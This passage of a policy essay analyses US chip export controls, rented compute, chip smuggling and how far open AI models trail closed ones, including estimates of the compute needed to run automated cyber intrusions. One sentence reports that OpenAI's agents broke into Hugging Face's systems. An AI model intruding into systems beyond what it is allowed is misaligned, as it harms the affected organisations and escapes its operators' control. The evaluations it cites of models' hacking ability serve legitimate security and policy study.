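The cap rises with a company's American sales, so a company that sold 200,000 H200s to American customers could apply to send 100,000 to China. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so two servers with eight chips each can hold one copy of Kimi K3, and 100,000 chips could hold 6,250 copies. BIS could still refuse the application or ask who the users would be.

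### The rule on rented computing power

Until November 2026, Chinese companies seemed free to rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy at home. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was outside the export rules because the seller ships nothing to the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers.

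The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when a seller knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, covered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) of computing power. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule was released on 16 November and took effect three days later.

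Press and legal accounts disagree about whom this affects. Under BIS's text, the restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, and the data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. The Vanguard USA (2026) describes them the same way. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead writes that they apply to data centres in the embargoed countries. That would have accomplished little, since chips for China already needed licences.

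Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) interprets the covered group more broadly, to include customers in, or controlled from, the listed countries. BIS does mention ownership and control, but in its instructions to data centres on checking customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) argues that these instructions stretch the meaning of "ultimate parent". A Singapore company with a Chinese owner can therefore expect questions, even if its lawyers can argue that the rule doesn't cover it.

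On any of these readings, the rule does not cover a criminal group in Romania, a novice in Ohio, or any data centre in the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that chips installed in American data centres have never been exported, so BIS's text does not reach a Chinese company that rents them. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check their customers, which would have covered such rentals, but it had not adopted the proposal.

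Selling access to a finished model can count toward the allowance, as can renting out bare chips. According to Holland & Knight, BIS wants a seller to consider whether a data centre's customer from an unlisted country trains models for a covered company or provides models to one. A host in Malaysia that runs an open model for Chinese businesses could therefore use up part of the allowance. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

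BIS puts much of the burden on sellers. A chip seller must get evidence of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't or can't supply enough, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion too likely. No licence is needed if the recipient belongs to an American company and the seller files monthly reports.

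BIS also claims that part of the ban on renting is not new. It now interprets the 2023 phrase "for an entity" to include a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A company that rents 700 H100s in a data centre that has 1,500 would still be under both limits.

The rule may not last in its current form. WilmerHale questions whether the export-control statute gives BIS authority over computing services. BIS had supported a bill to provide that authority, the Remote Access Security Act, but Congress had not passed it when BIS issued the rule.

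### What 12 million TPP can run

The threshold is easier to judge as a number of machines:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

A data centre can therefore let covered companies use 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold. Running one copy of Kimi K3 takes at least 24 H100s, and using 32 leaves more memory for long texts. With 32 chips per copy, 757 chips can run 23 copies.

| Model and hardware | Chips per copy | Most chips under the threshold | Copies |
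|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B on H100s | 1 | 757 | 757 |
| Kimi K3 on H100s, at the minimum | 24 | 757 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 on H100s, with room for long texts | 32 | 757 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 on B300s | 8 | 222 | 27 |

The small-order exception of January 2025 was more generous. It would have allowed 1,700 H100s, enough to hold 53 copies of the model at 32 chips each. BIS considered that number of chips too small to be a significant security risk.

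Each copy can also serve many conversations at once. At the earlier rate of about 123 million tokens per chip per day, 757 H100s running K3 could process 93 billion tokens a day. That would be enough for 66 intrusions as large as the one CrowdStrike measured, even without caching, or about 930 attempts of the size AISI allowed on its simulated network. Renting the chips would cost roughly $100,000 a day.

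Training a large model on the same hardware would be slow. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, took about 19 million chip-hours to train by the earlier estimate, and 757 H100s would need 2.9 years to supply them. Finishing in three months would take more than 8,000 chips.

The threshold is low enough to obstruct a serious training run but high enough to let users run dozens of copies of a very large open model. This fits the aim that Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials state in their summary, to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) also describes the rule as a limit on training. In the background to the rule, however, BIS writes of "training or running" models and lists cyber-espionage, weapons development and disinformation among the dangers. The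 threshold could also limit running models, but only for users who need many copies. By the earlier estimate for military staff work, 757 H100s would serve about 5,800 people.

A user can also spread his copies of a model among data centres. BIS counts sites as one if they share work, even if only a digital network connects them. Training requires sites to share work in this way, but running separate copies of a finished model doesn't. Ten unconnected companies could each rent out 757 H100s, enough for 230 copies of K3 in all, without any of them crossing the threshold. BIS might argue that a customer who splits his requests among the ten has linked them, but it would first have to find out that they share a customer.

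Electricity use won't reveal him either. Based on Sastry and colleagues' figure for a large cluster, 757 H100s draw just under one megawatt before cooling. In May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 8,000 H100s.

### How many chips get through anyway

A large buyer can also get around the controls through diversion. Nobody knows how many chips reach China this way, and the available figures measure different things.

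The lowest estimates of chip smuggling come from court cases. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $26,000 each, that is about 6,000 chips. Prosecutors count only what they think they can prove, so the true total must be higher unless many of the attempts failed.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips had reached China in three months. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because anyone estimating the total has to infer it from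 scattered evidence about individual deals.

This uncertainty hardly matters for hackers, because even 10,000 H100s, the bottom of the range, would hold 312 copies of K3 and exceed the 8,100 chips needed for 10,000 intrusions a day under the earlier estimate. It matters a lot for an army, because by the same estimate as before, 10,000 chips would handle the staff work of about 77,000 people, and 140,000 chips would handle the work of more than a million. Most smuggled chips presumably go to technology companies, so an army would get only part of either amount.

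#### Megaspeed

The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company. According to the Associated Press, it provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, and is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, some of which may have ended with chips in China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found the chips where they were supposed to be.

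Megaspeed is known to have rented chips in Malaysia to Chinese firms, but it is only suspected of diverting chips to China. Before November 2026 it could plausibly claim that the rentals were lawful, whatever BIS now says about its 2023 rule. Shipping the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal at any time since the controls began.

If the $12 billion figure is right, the deals were worth about 460,000 H100s at $26,000 each, though they probably included newer chips and other equipment. If 1% of that had been diverted, it would have been 4,600 chips, enough to run 143 copies of K3.

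Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before BIS issued its rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have sped up the rule, but the idea was older. Lawmakers had already proposed the Remote Access Security Act, and *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the rule as long-awaited.

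### Checking where a chip is

Paperwork can record where a seller sent a chip but not where it is now, so some lawmakers want a way to verify where chips are. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department six months to require location verification in advanced chips for export. It would also have required sellers to report evidence of diversion.

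The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance to the chip ≤ 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a signal from Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 km, so it could be in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but tampering with the network can't make it look closer.

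Someone who extracted the key could have a different machine in Singapore respond in the chip's place, or could leave the chip disconnected. If the chip didn't respond, the authorities would know that something might be wrong, but not where the chip had gone. Some lawful owners also keep their machines offline for security.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed software of this kind, which estimates what country a chip is in, partly from such delays, and that customers could choose to install it. Smugglers would not install it, so a voluntary tool mostly helps honest data centres show that their chips are still in place. That would be useful to a seller who has to satisfy BIS about its customers.

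In August 2025, Nvidia publicly objected to a stronger measure, a switch for disabling chips remotely, arguing that hackers would find and exploit any such control. A tool that only reports a chip's location is less dangerous, but foreign buyers may not trust American assurances about what it does. A few days before Nvidia's objection, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected security risks in its H20 chip.

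Even perfect verification of chips' locations would not have settled the argument about renting, because a chip in a Malaysian data centre passes the test whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. Verification might deter someone from moving servers to China, and it would give investigators a reason to visit a data centre whose chips stopped responding. Malaysia plans instead to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use, its trade minister said in November, according to The Vanguard USA.

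### Evidence from large buyers

The controls clearly affect companies that need a lot of chips. According to National Law Review, demand for the most advanced chips fell steeply in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where new data centres supplied computing power to Chinese customers. Some Chinese companies would have wanted foreign data centres anyway, to be near foreign customers. But the industry would have had much less reason to rely on computing power from abroad if it could have bought chips freely at home.

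Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because the supply of AI chips was limited. Executives who blame the controls may have other reasons for spending less, but Tencent had the money and had already announced its original plan. DeepSeek's founder also complained about the limited supply of chips.

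This evidence shows that the controls make computing power slower and more expensive to get, but not that they deny it to anyone altogether. Companies that couldn't buy chips rented them, and some presumably bought smuggled ones. BIS has been trying since November to close the rental route. Data centres that already serve covered companies above the threshold have until about 17 February 2027 to get licences, and nobody can yet know how many will lose those customers.

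The evidence is also about companies, which publish accounts and talk to investors, while the Chinese army does neither. An army buying in the same market probably faces some of the same shortage, but a government can supply its army first and leave civilian companies to bear most of the loss.

### If all sales stopped tomorrow

Export controls mainly limit the supply of new chips, but the harm a user can do at any moment depends on the chips already available. Even if all sales of advanced chips to covered countries and companies stopped tomorrow, smuggling ended, and Chinese factories supplied no replacements, hostile users would still have the chips that their countries already own.

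Suppose also that 10% of the chips fail or wear out each year, and that better open models halve the number of chips needed for a given task each year. The halving is an assumption, but Epoch AI's finding that gaming cards reach frontier exam scores within about a year suggests that it could even be too cautious. Finally, suppose that a rival country doubles its own stock every year. After t years,

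chips left = 0.9^t,

work on today's tasks = 0.9^t × 2^t,

stock relative to the rival = 0.9^t ÷ 2^t,

with each quantity set to 1 at the start.

| Years after sales stop | Chips left | Work on today's tasks | Stock relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 1.8 times | 45% |
| 3 | 73% | 5.8 times | 9% |
| 5 | 59% | 19 times | 2% |

After five years the country has lost two fifths of its chips, but it can do about 19 times as much of any task that today's models can do. If the task is writing fraudulent messages or attacking networks whose owners have not improved their defences, the embargo has limited the increase in harm but has not reduced harm below today's level. In a contest with a rival who keeps buying chips, however, the country falls far behind, because the rival also benefits from better models.

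The result depends on somebody continuing to publish better open models. If nobody did, the middle column would shrink with the stock, and a user would have 59% of his present capacity after five years. Even that loss would be too slow for an embargo to stop an attack next month.

BIS has tried to control chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review, a foreign data centre may need authorisation if it starts to use installed chips to serve covered companies above the threshold, even if it bought the chips lawfully. BIS can fine or prosecute people who ignore this requirement, but they are often beyond the reach of American courts. The penalty BIS names for existing data centres that fail to get a licence is "future export restrictions", which deters only operators who hope to buy more American chips. If sales stopped completely, BIS would lose much of its influence over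 the chips it has already allowed to be exported.

### What this means for the four users

Export controls put no real limit on the lone novice, who needs only one copy of a model that fits on a gaming card. In most countries he can buy the card in a shop and run the model without going through a data centre's checks. If all sales of data-centre chips stopped, he might pay more for a second-hand card.

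Export controls don't limit criminal groups much more. The whole Vapor Panda campaign could have run on 26 H100s for 11 days, about a thirtieth of what a data centre may supply to covered companies without a licence. The controls don't cover groups outside the embargoed countries. A group in Russia would have trouble buying a server openly, but it could rent a few dozen chips through a shell company or steal access to them. Controls might raise the general price of computing power, which would matter to a group that wanted to attack thousands of networks on thin profits.

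A state hacking group can get the computing power it needs to break into a chosen network. Export controls would limit it only if it wanted to attack networks on a huge scale. Ten thousand attempts a day would take about 8,100 H100s, nearly eleven times the threshold. A Chinese group could ask its government for those chips, but the government would have to divert them from other uses. North Korea has fewer chips to reassign, so it is probably more constrained.

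Export controls do limit a military, at least for now. By the earlier estimate, giving a million staff the help of a model like K3 would take 130,000 H100s, about 170 times the threshold. An army can't rely on secretly renting that many chips abroad. It could use chips already in its country and smuggled ones, so the controls reduce the scale of what it does and delay its growth without preventing any particular use. The licences BIS has been willing to consider since January 2026 could weaken even this limit. BIS still forbids sales to military users, but a government can requisition a civilian company's lawfully bought chips for its army.

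## Whether scarce training chips hold back open models

The indirect argument for chip controls is that they keep open models weaker, since most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies that are short of chips. The argument depends on whether the shortage is what keeps open models behind closed ones, and on whether defenders can make good use of the extra time.

### How far behind the open models are

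Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag covers January to May 2026. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The test is lenient because they counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of resampled sets of results. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The gap averaged 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

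Public benchmarks probably overstate how well open models perform, because their developers seem to tune them harder for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference may come from hosting companies that run open models badly during private tests. Doubling Epoch's four-month gap would give eight months.

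The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also estimated a lag of eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, the model looked about two months behind. On CAISI's own benchmarks, some of them unpublished, it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but only 44% against 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

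AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models' lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short exercises, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, but its overall ability level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model at hacking by October was GLM-5.3, which lagged by 6 to 7 months.

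| Evaluator | Open model | What the evaluator measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
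| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The evaluators used different tests, so the last column is not reliable evidence of a trend. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A closed laboratory pulls ahead with something new, such as reasoning at length, and the others work out how it did so and catch up. If so, the lag at any given time depends partly on how recently a closed laboratory pulled ahead.

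Kimi K3 is hard to place on this scale because UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but K3 was clearly behind the leading American models. The two institutes used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code, while the best models managed it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

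K3 nevertheless finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, within about four months of Mythos Preview's first success. At a 10% success rate, a hacker needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with 7 attempts at Mythos Preview's 30%. He can make up for the weaker model by running it about three times as often. (One success in ten is thin evidence, though. K3's true rate could be under 1% or over 40%.)

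Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. The article treats K3's release ten weeks later as a sign of how fast such a lead can shrink. But K3's most impressive results were on other kinds of test, so they don't refute his estimate.

### How much of the gap comes from chips

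No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to ChinaTalk (2026), which cites Epoch's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ for the largest. Epoch estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, so the largest American runs used between 3 and 25 times as much compute as the largest Chinese ones. The range is wide because Epoch considers both American figures speculative.

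| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute in FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | closed | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

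A model's score depends on more than training compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 about six months later, using roughly an eleventh of the compute. It slightly outscored Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute, although Epoch thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Within China, the closed Qwen3-Max used more compute than either open model and scored lower.

Export controls don't explain all of the gap between open and closed models. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120B two days before it released GPT-5, and the open model scored 9 points lower. OpenAI could have published a better open model but chose not to. Mistral can buy Nvidia's chips because it is a French company, but National Law Review describes its current flagship as a strong open model, not a frontier one. Developers also need money to buy chips, and few companies have as much as OpenAI or Google.

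Still, the shortage of chips is severe. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, so a developer with a tenth of the chips tries fewer ideas as well as training smaller models.

### Why the leaders stay ahead while abilities spread

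In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain how abilities can spread to poorer developers without the richer ones losing their lead. Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance, so more developers can afford to reach it (the "access effect"). But a developer with a large budget benefits from the same improvements and can reach a higher level than before (the "performance effect").

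Suppose that better algorithms alone cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that costs 10²⁶ FLOP today will then cost

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in three years, less than Kimi K2.5 took. At 30% of an H100's maximum speed, the bill falls from about 94 million chip-hours to 3.5 million, or from $520 million to $19 million at $5.60 an hour. The 757 H100s that a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence would take 14 years to train the model today and just over six months in three years' time. Meanwhile, a developer who still has 10²⁶ FLOP to spend can train a model that would have cost 2.7 × 10²⁷ at the start.

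It is plausible that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year. In Epoch's data, DeepSeek-V3 scored 7 points higher than the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, and used less than a sixth of the compute. That implies a 2.8-fold reduction a year, or slightly more, though a single pair of models can't establish a trend.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of the lag that a shortage of compute would cause by itself. If both sides use equally good methods and differ only in how much compute they have, then

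lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth),

where the compute gap is how many times more compute the leader has, and yearly growth is the follower's gain from better methods multiplied by its gain from more chips. Sastry and colleagues' figure of a doubling every six months means a fourfold gain in training compute each year. Multiplied by three for better methods, this gives twelvefold growth, and a tenfold gap then produces a lag of 11 months. If the follower can only double its compute each year, the lag is 15 months.

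A tenfold shortage of compute would produce a longer lag than the 4 to 8 months that evaluators have measured. If growth is twelvefold a year, the measured lag corresponds to a compute gap of only two to five times, so Chinese developers must be making up the remaining factor of two to four in some other way. All of this depends on growth rates that nobody knows well.

The formula also suggests that export controls would delay open models by only a few months if they left Chinese developers with half the chips they would otherwise have had. At twelvefold growth, doubling the compute gap lengthens the lag by a little over three months, and tripling it by five. Ho still does not expect the gap in abilities to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres at enormous cost while Chinese companies struggle to get chips. He quotes Tang Jie of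 Z.ai as saying that the gap may be widening.

### Copying and distillation

A follower can save compute by learning from the leader's discoveries. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, the protein model, within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Ho doubts that learning from the leader makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute. The follower still has to work out which ideas matter and spend months on a new training run, and the leader can also copy from published models.

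He thinks distillation helps more. A model trained on a stronger model's answers gets examples of good reasoning without having to find them by trial and error.

DeepSeek demonstrated how well this works by distilling its R1 model into smaller ones from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its answers scored 72.6%. Epoch AI puts the text needed for such training at around 4 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

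6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or some 720 hours on one H100, which would rent for about $4,000. This leaves out the much larger cost of training the Qwen model in the first place, and the cost of generating R1's answers. Even so, it is hard to see how a control on chips could prevent the distillation step.

Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Distilled models also tend to do better on particular benchmarks than on other tasks. A developer who wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task still has to let the model practise by itself, which takes chips. Ho's "weak guess" is that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. That fits the factor of two to four above, although both numbers are rough.

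People disagree about how much distillation contributed to the leading Chinese models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks distillation from closed American models contributed at most a relatively small amount to Moonshot's K3, which he credits to the company's work on data, algorithms and training. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, agrees that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers and strong models of their own, but argues that distillation provides the final, expensive improvement from a strong model to one near the frontier.

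These views are closer than they sound, since a small share of a model's total ability could still be most of what brings it near the frontier. The policy question is how much the lag would grow if American companies managed to stop distillation. If Chinese developers lost a threefold saving in compute, it would grow by about five months, according to the formula.

K3's poor hacking results may be a sign that such a change is possible. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain them. It could do so because a student model can't learn from answers its teacher refuses to give, and American companies block many hacking requests and keep some of their strongest models from the public. Moonshot may also just have put less effort into hacking than into web design.

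### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. It gives defenders who have access to the best closed models a chance to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model that is equally good at exploiting them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos Preview for defence (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Those organisations had less than four months to use it before people could download K3, and organisations outside the project had no access to it during that time.

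How much the time is worth depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they repair vulnerable networks at a steady pace, so that

share still vulnerable = 0.5^(delay ÷ time to repair half).

If a well-run industry can repair half of its vulnerable networks in six months, 63% are still vulnerable after a four-month delay and 40% after an eight-month delay. If hospitals need two years to repair half of theirs, the figures are 89% and 79%, so the longer delay would help them only slightly more than the shorter one.

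Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, makes a similar point in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, takes the other side. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and he argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. If he is right, weaker open models would also make it harder for defenders to stop attacks.

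Sometimes the lag does not help defenders. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix some time before users receive the update, and an attacker who studies the fix can work out the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Open models are therefore already good enough to attack Firefox before its users get the update. Keeping next year's open models weak would not prevent these attacks, though a better closed model might help Mozilla ship updates sooner.

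The same few months would probably help less against biological weapons, where Amodei expects defences to take years. A government that learned of the danger from a closed model could tighten checks on laboratories that sell DNA within six months, but it could not develop and stock a vaccine in that time.

### Who decides to publish

An open model has to be published by somebody, and a government or a company can decide against it however many chips it has.

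The US AI Diffusion Rule controlled closed models through an entry in the export-control list, ECCN 4E091. The entry required a licence to send a model's weights abroad if the model had taken at least 10²⁶ operations to train. It could also cover models trained in other countries on American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally have refused licences for countries outside a short list of allies.

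BIS left published weights out of the rule because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal it. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

The AI Diffusion Rule was still law after May 2025, when many people thought it had ended. National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that BIS had only told its staff not to enforce the rule. BIS could have revived it without notice. BIS formally rescinded the regulations behind the rule on 16 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. That should mean ECCN 4E091 is gone too.

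China may now do more to restrict open models than the United States has. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export freely. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

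- it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten.

Because chips are scarce, no Chinese model released so far would meet the FLOP condition. Four, including K3, would meet the parameter condition, according to ChinaTalk, although the draft excludes weights that are already public. A developer could avoid the parameter condition by making a model slightly smaller. The ranking condition is the vaguest and could matter most, because a model might qualify through its overall performance, a special skill or its number of users.

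The draft would also ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. As of 20 November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the changes as a proposal, with comments due by 15 November. But companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. These exports include licensing model weights for use abroad, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm JT&N.

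The final rules may not stop anyone from publishing weights. Shivam reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson said open-source technology would get immediate clearance once a company filed for it, but also cites the analyst Alex Colville's doubts about what this means in practice. People abroad could still use hosted Chinese models, which the ministry has said it won't restrict. The rules cover exports, so they aren't designed to keep a model from a hacking group inside China.

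Chinese companies have become more careful about releasing open models. In November, the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the government's proposal, but the companies had other reasons too. Ho had noticed Alibaba moving toward closed releases in April, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models were approaching the point where they could do real harm.

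Leaving hacking material out of a model's training may protect better than teaching the model to refuse, because a new owner would have to supply the missing knowledge. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, says this approach balances cost and effectiveness well but that no method removes the risk completely. A review before release guarantees less. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews of the model and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems, but two months later Epoch used the model to attack Firefox.

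Chinese developers can't take back K3, GLM-5.3 or the DeepSeek models that hackers already use. If their next open models are worse at hacking, hackers will keep using the old ones, and open models will fall further behind closed models at hacking for reasons that have little to do with chips.

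## What the history of open computing says about hardware dominance

Nobody can recall the models that hackers already have, so the direct argument works only if the United States and its allies keep control of the chip supply for years. This looks achievable in light of the historical claim that American companies and universities once gave away a great deal of software, even to adversaries, and that the United States could safely let them because American companies dominated the hardware it ran on.

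The claim can mean three things. Hardware dominance may have *caused* the openness, because companies that made their money from machines had little reason to charge for programs. It may have made the openness *safe*, because rivals who copied the programs had no good machines to run them on. Or the openness may have *sustained* the dominance, because free programs kept customers buying American machines. The direct argument depends on the claim about safety, while people who want American companies to publish more models rely mainly on the claim that openness sustained dominance.

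### IBM gave its programs away, then stopped

In the 1960s IBM dominated the computer industry and supplied programs with its machines. According to *Open Source Computing Notes*, a set of course notes from Loyola University Chicago, the programs almost always came as source code, and inefficient ones helped IBM by making customers want faster hardware. But the Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product* says that many manufacturers included free programs with their computers. Most of them were not dominant, so selling hardware was apparently enough reason to include free programs, even without dominance.

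IBM stopped sharing its software openly while it was still dominant. It began selling application programs separately from its hardware in 1969, after the US government sued it for monopolization. In 1983 it announced that it would supply some programs only as object code, which machines can run but people can't easily read. Five years later, the Los Angeles Times article *Fujitsu to Pay Big Premium for IBM Data* still described IBM as dominating the world market for mainframes, the large computers that businesses ran on.

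By the time IBM closed its code, competitors were selling machines that ran the same programs. In 1982 IBM accused Fujitsu of illegally copying its operating software, and the dispute lasted until arbitrators set terms in 1988. Once a customer could run IBM's programs on a Japanese machine, giving the programs away no longer guaranteed the sale of an IBM computer. IBM may have had other reasons for closing its code, but the timing is consistent with this one.

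The law mattered too. IT Jungle (2014) argues that a 1956 settlement with the US Department of Justice shaped the business practices behind IBM's most successful computers. A separate settlement that year kept AT&T, the telephone monopoly, out of the computer business. Hardware dominance can't explain why AT&T later licensed its Unix operating system to universities cheaply, with the source code, because Unix ran on other companies' machines. Nor can it explain Linux, the free operating system that Linus Torvalds began in 1991 as a student in Helsinki.

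### Why hardware sellers like free software

Economists call products complements when people buy them to use together, like printers and ink. Suppose a company will pay up to $100,000 for a computer and a program to run on it. If the program costs $30,000, the computer's maker can charge at most $70,000. If the program is free, the maker can charge up to $100,000.

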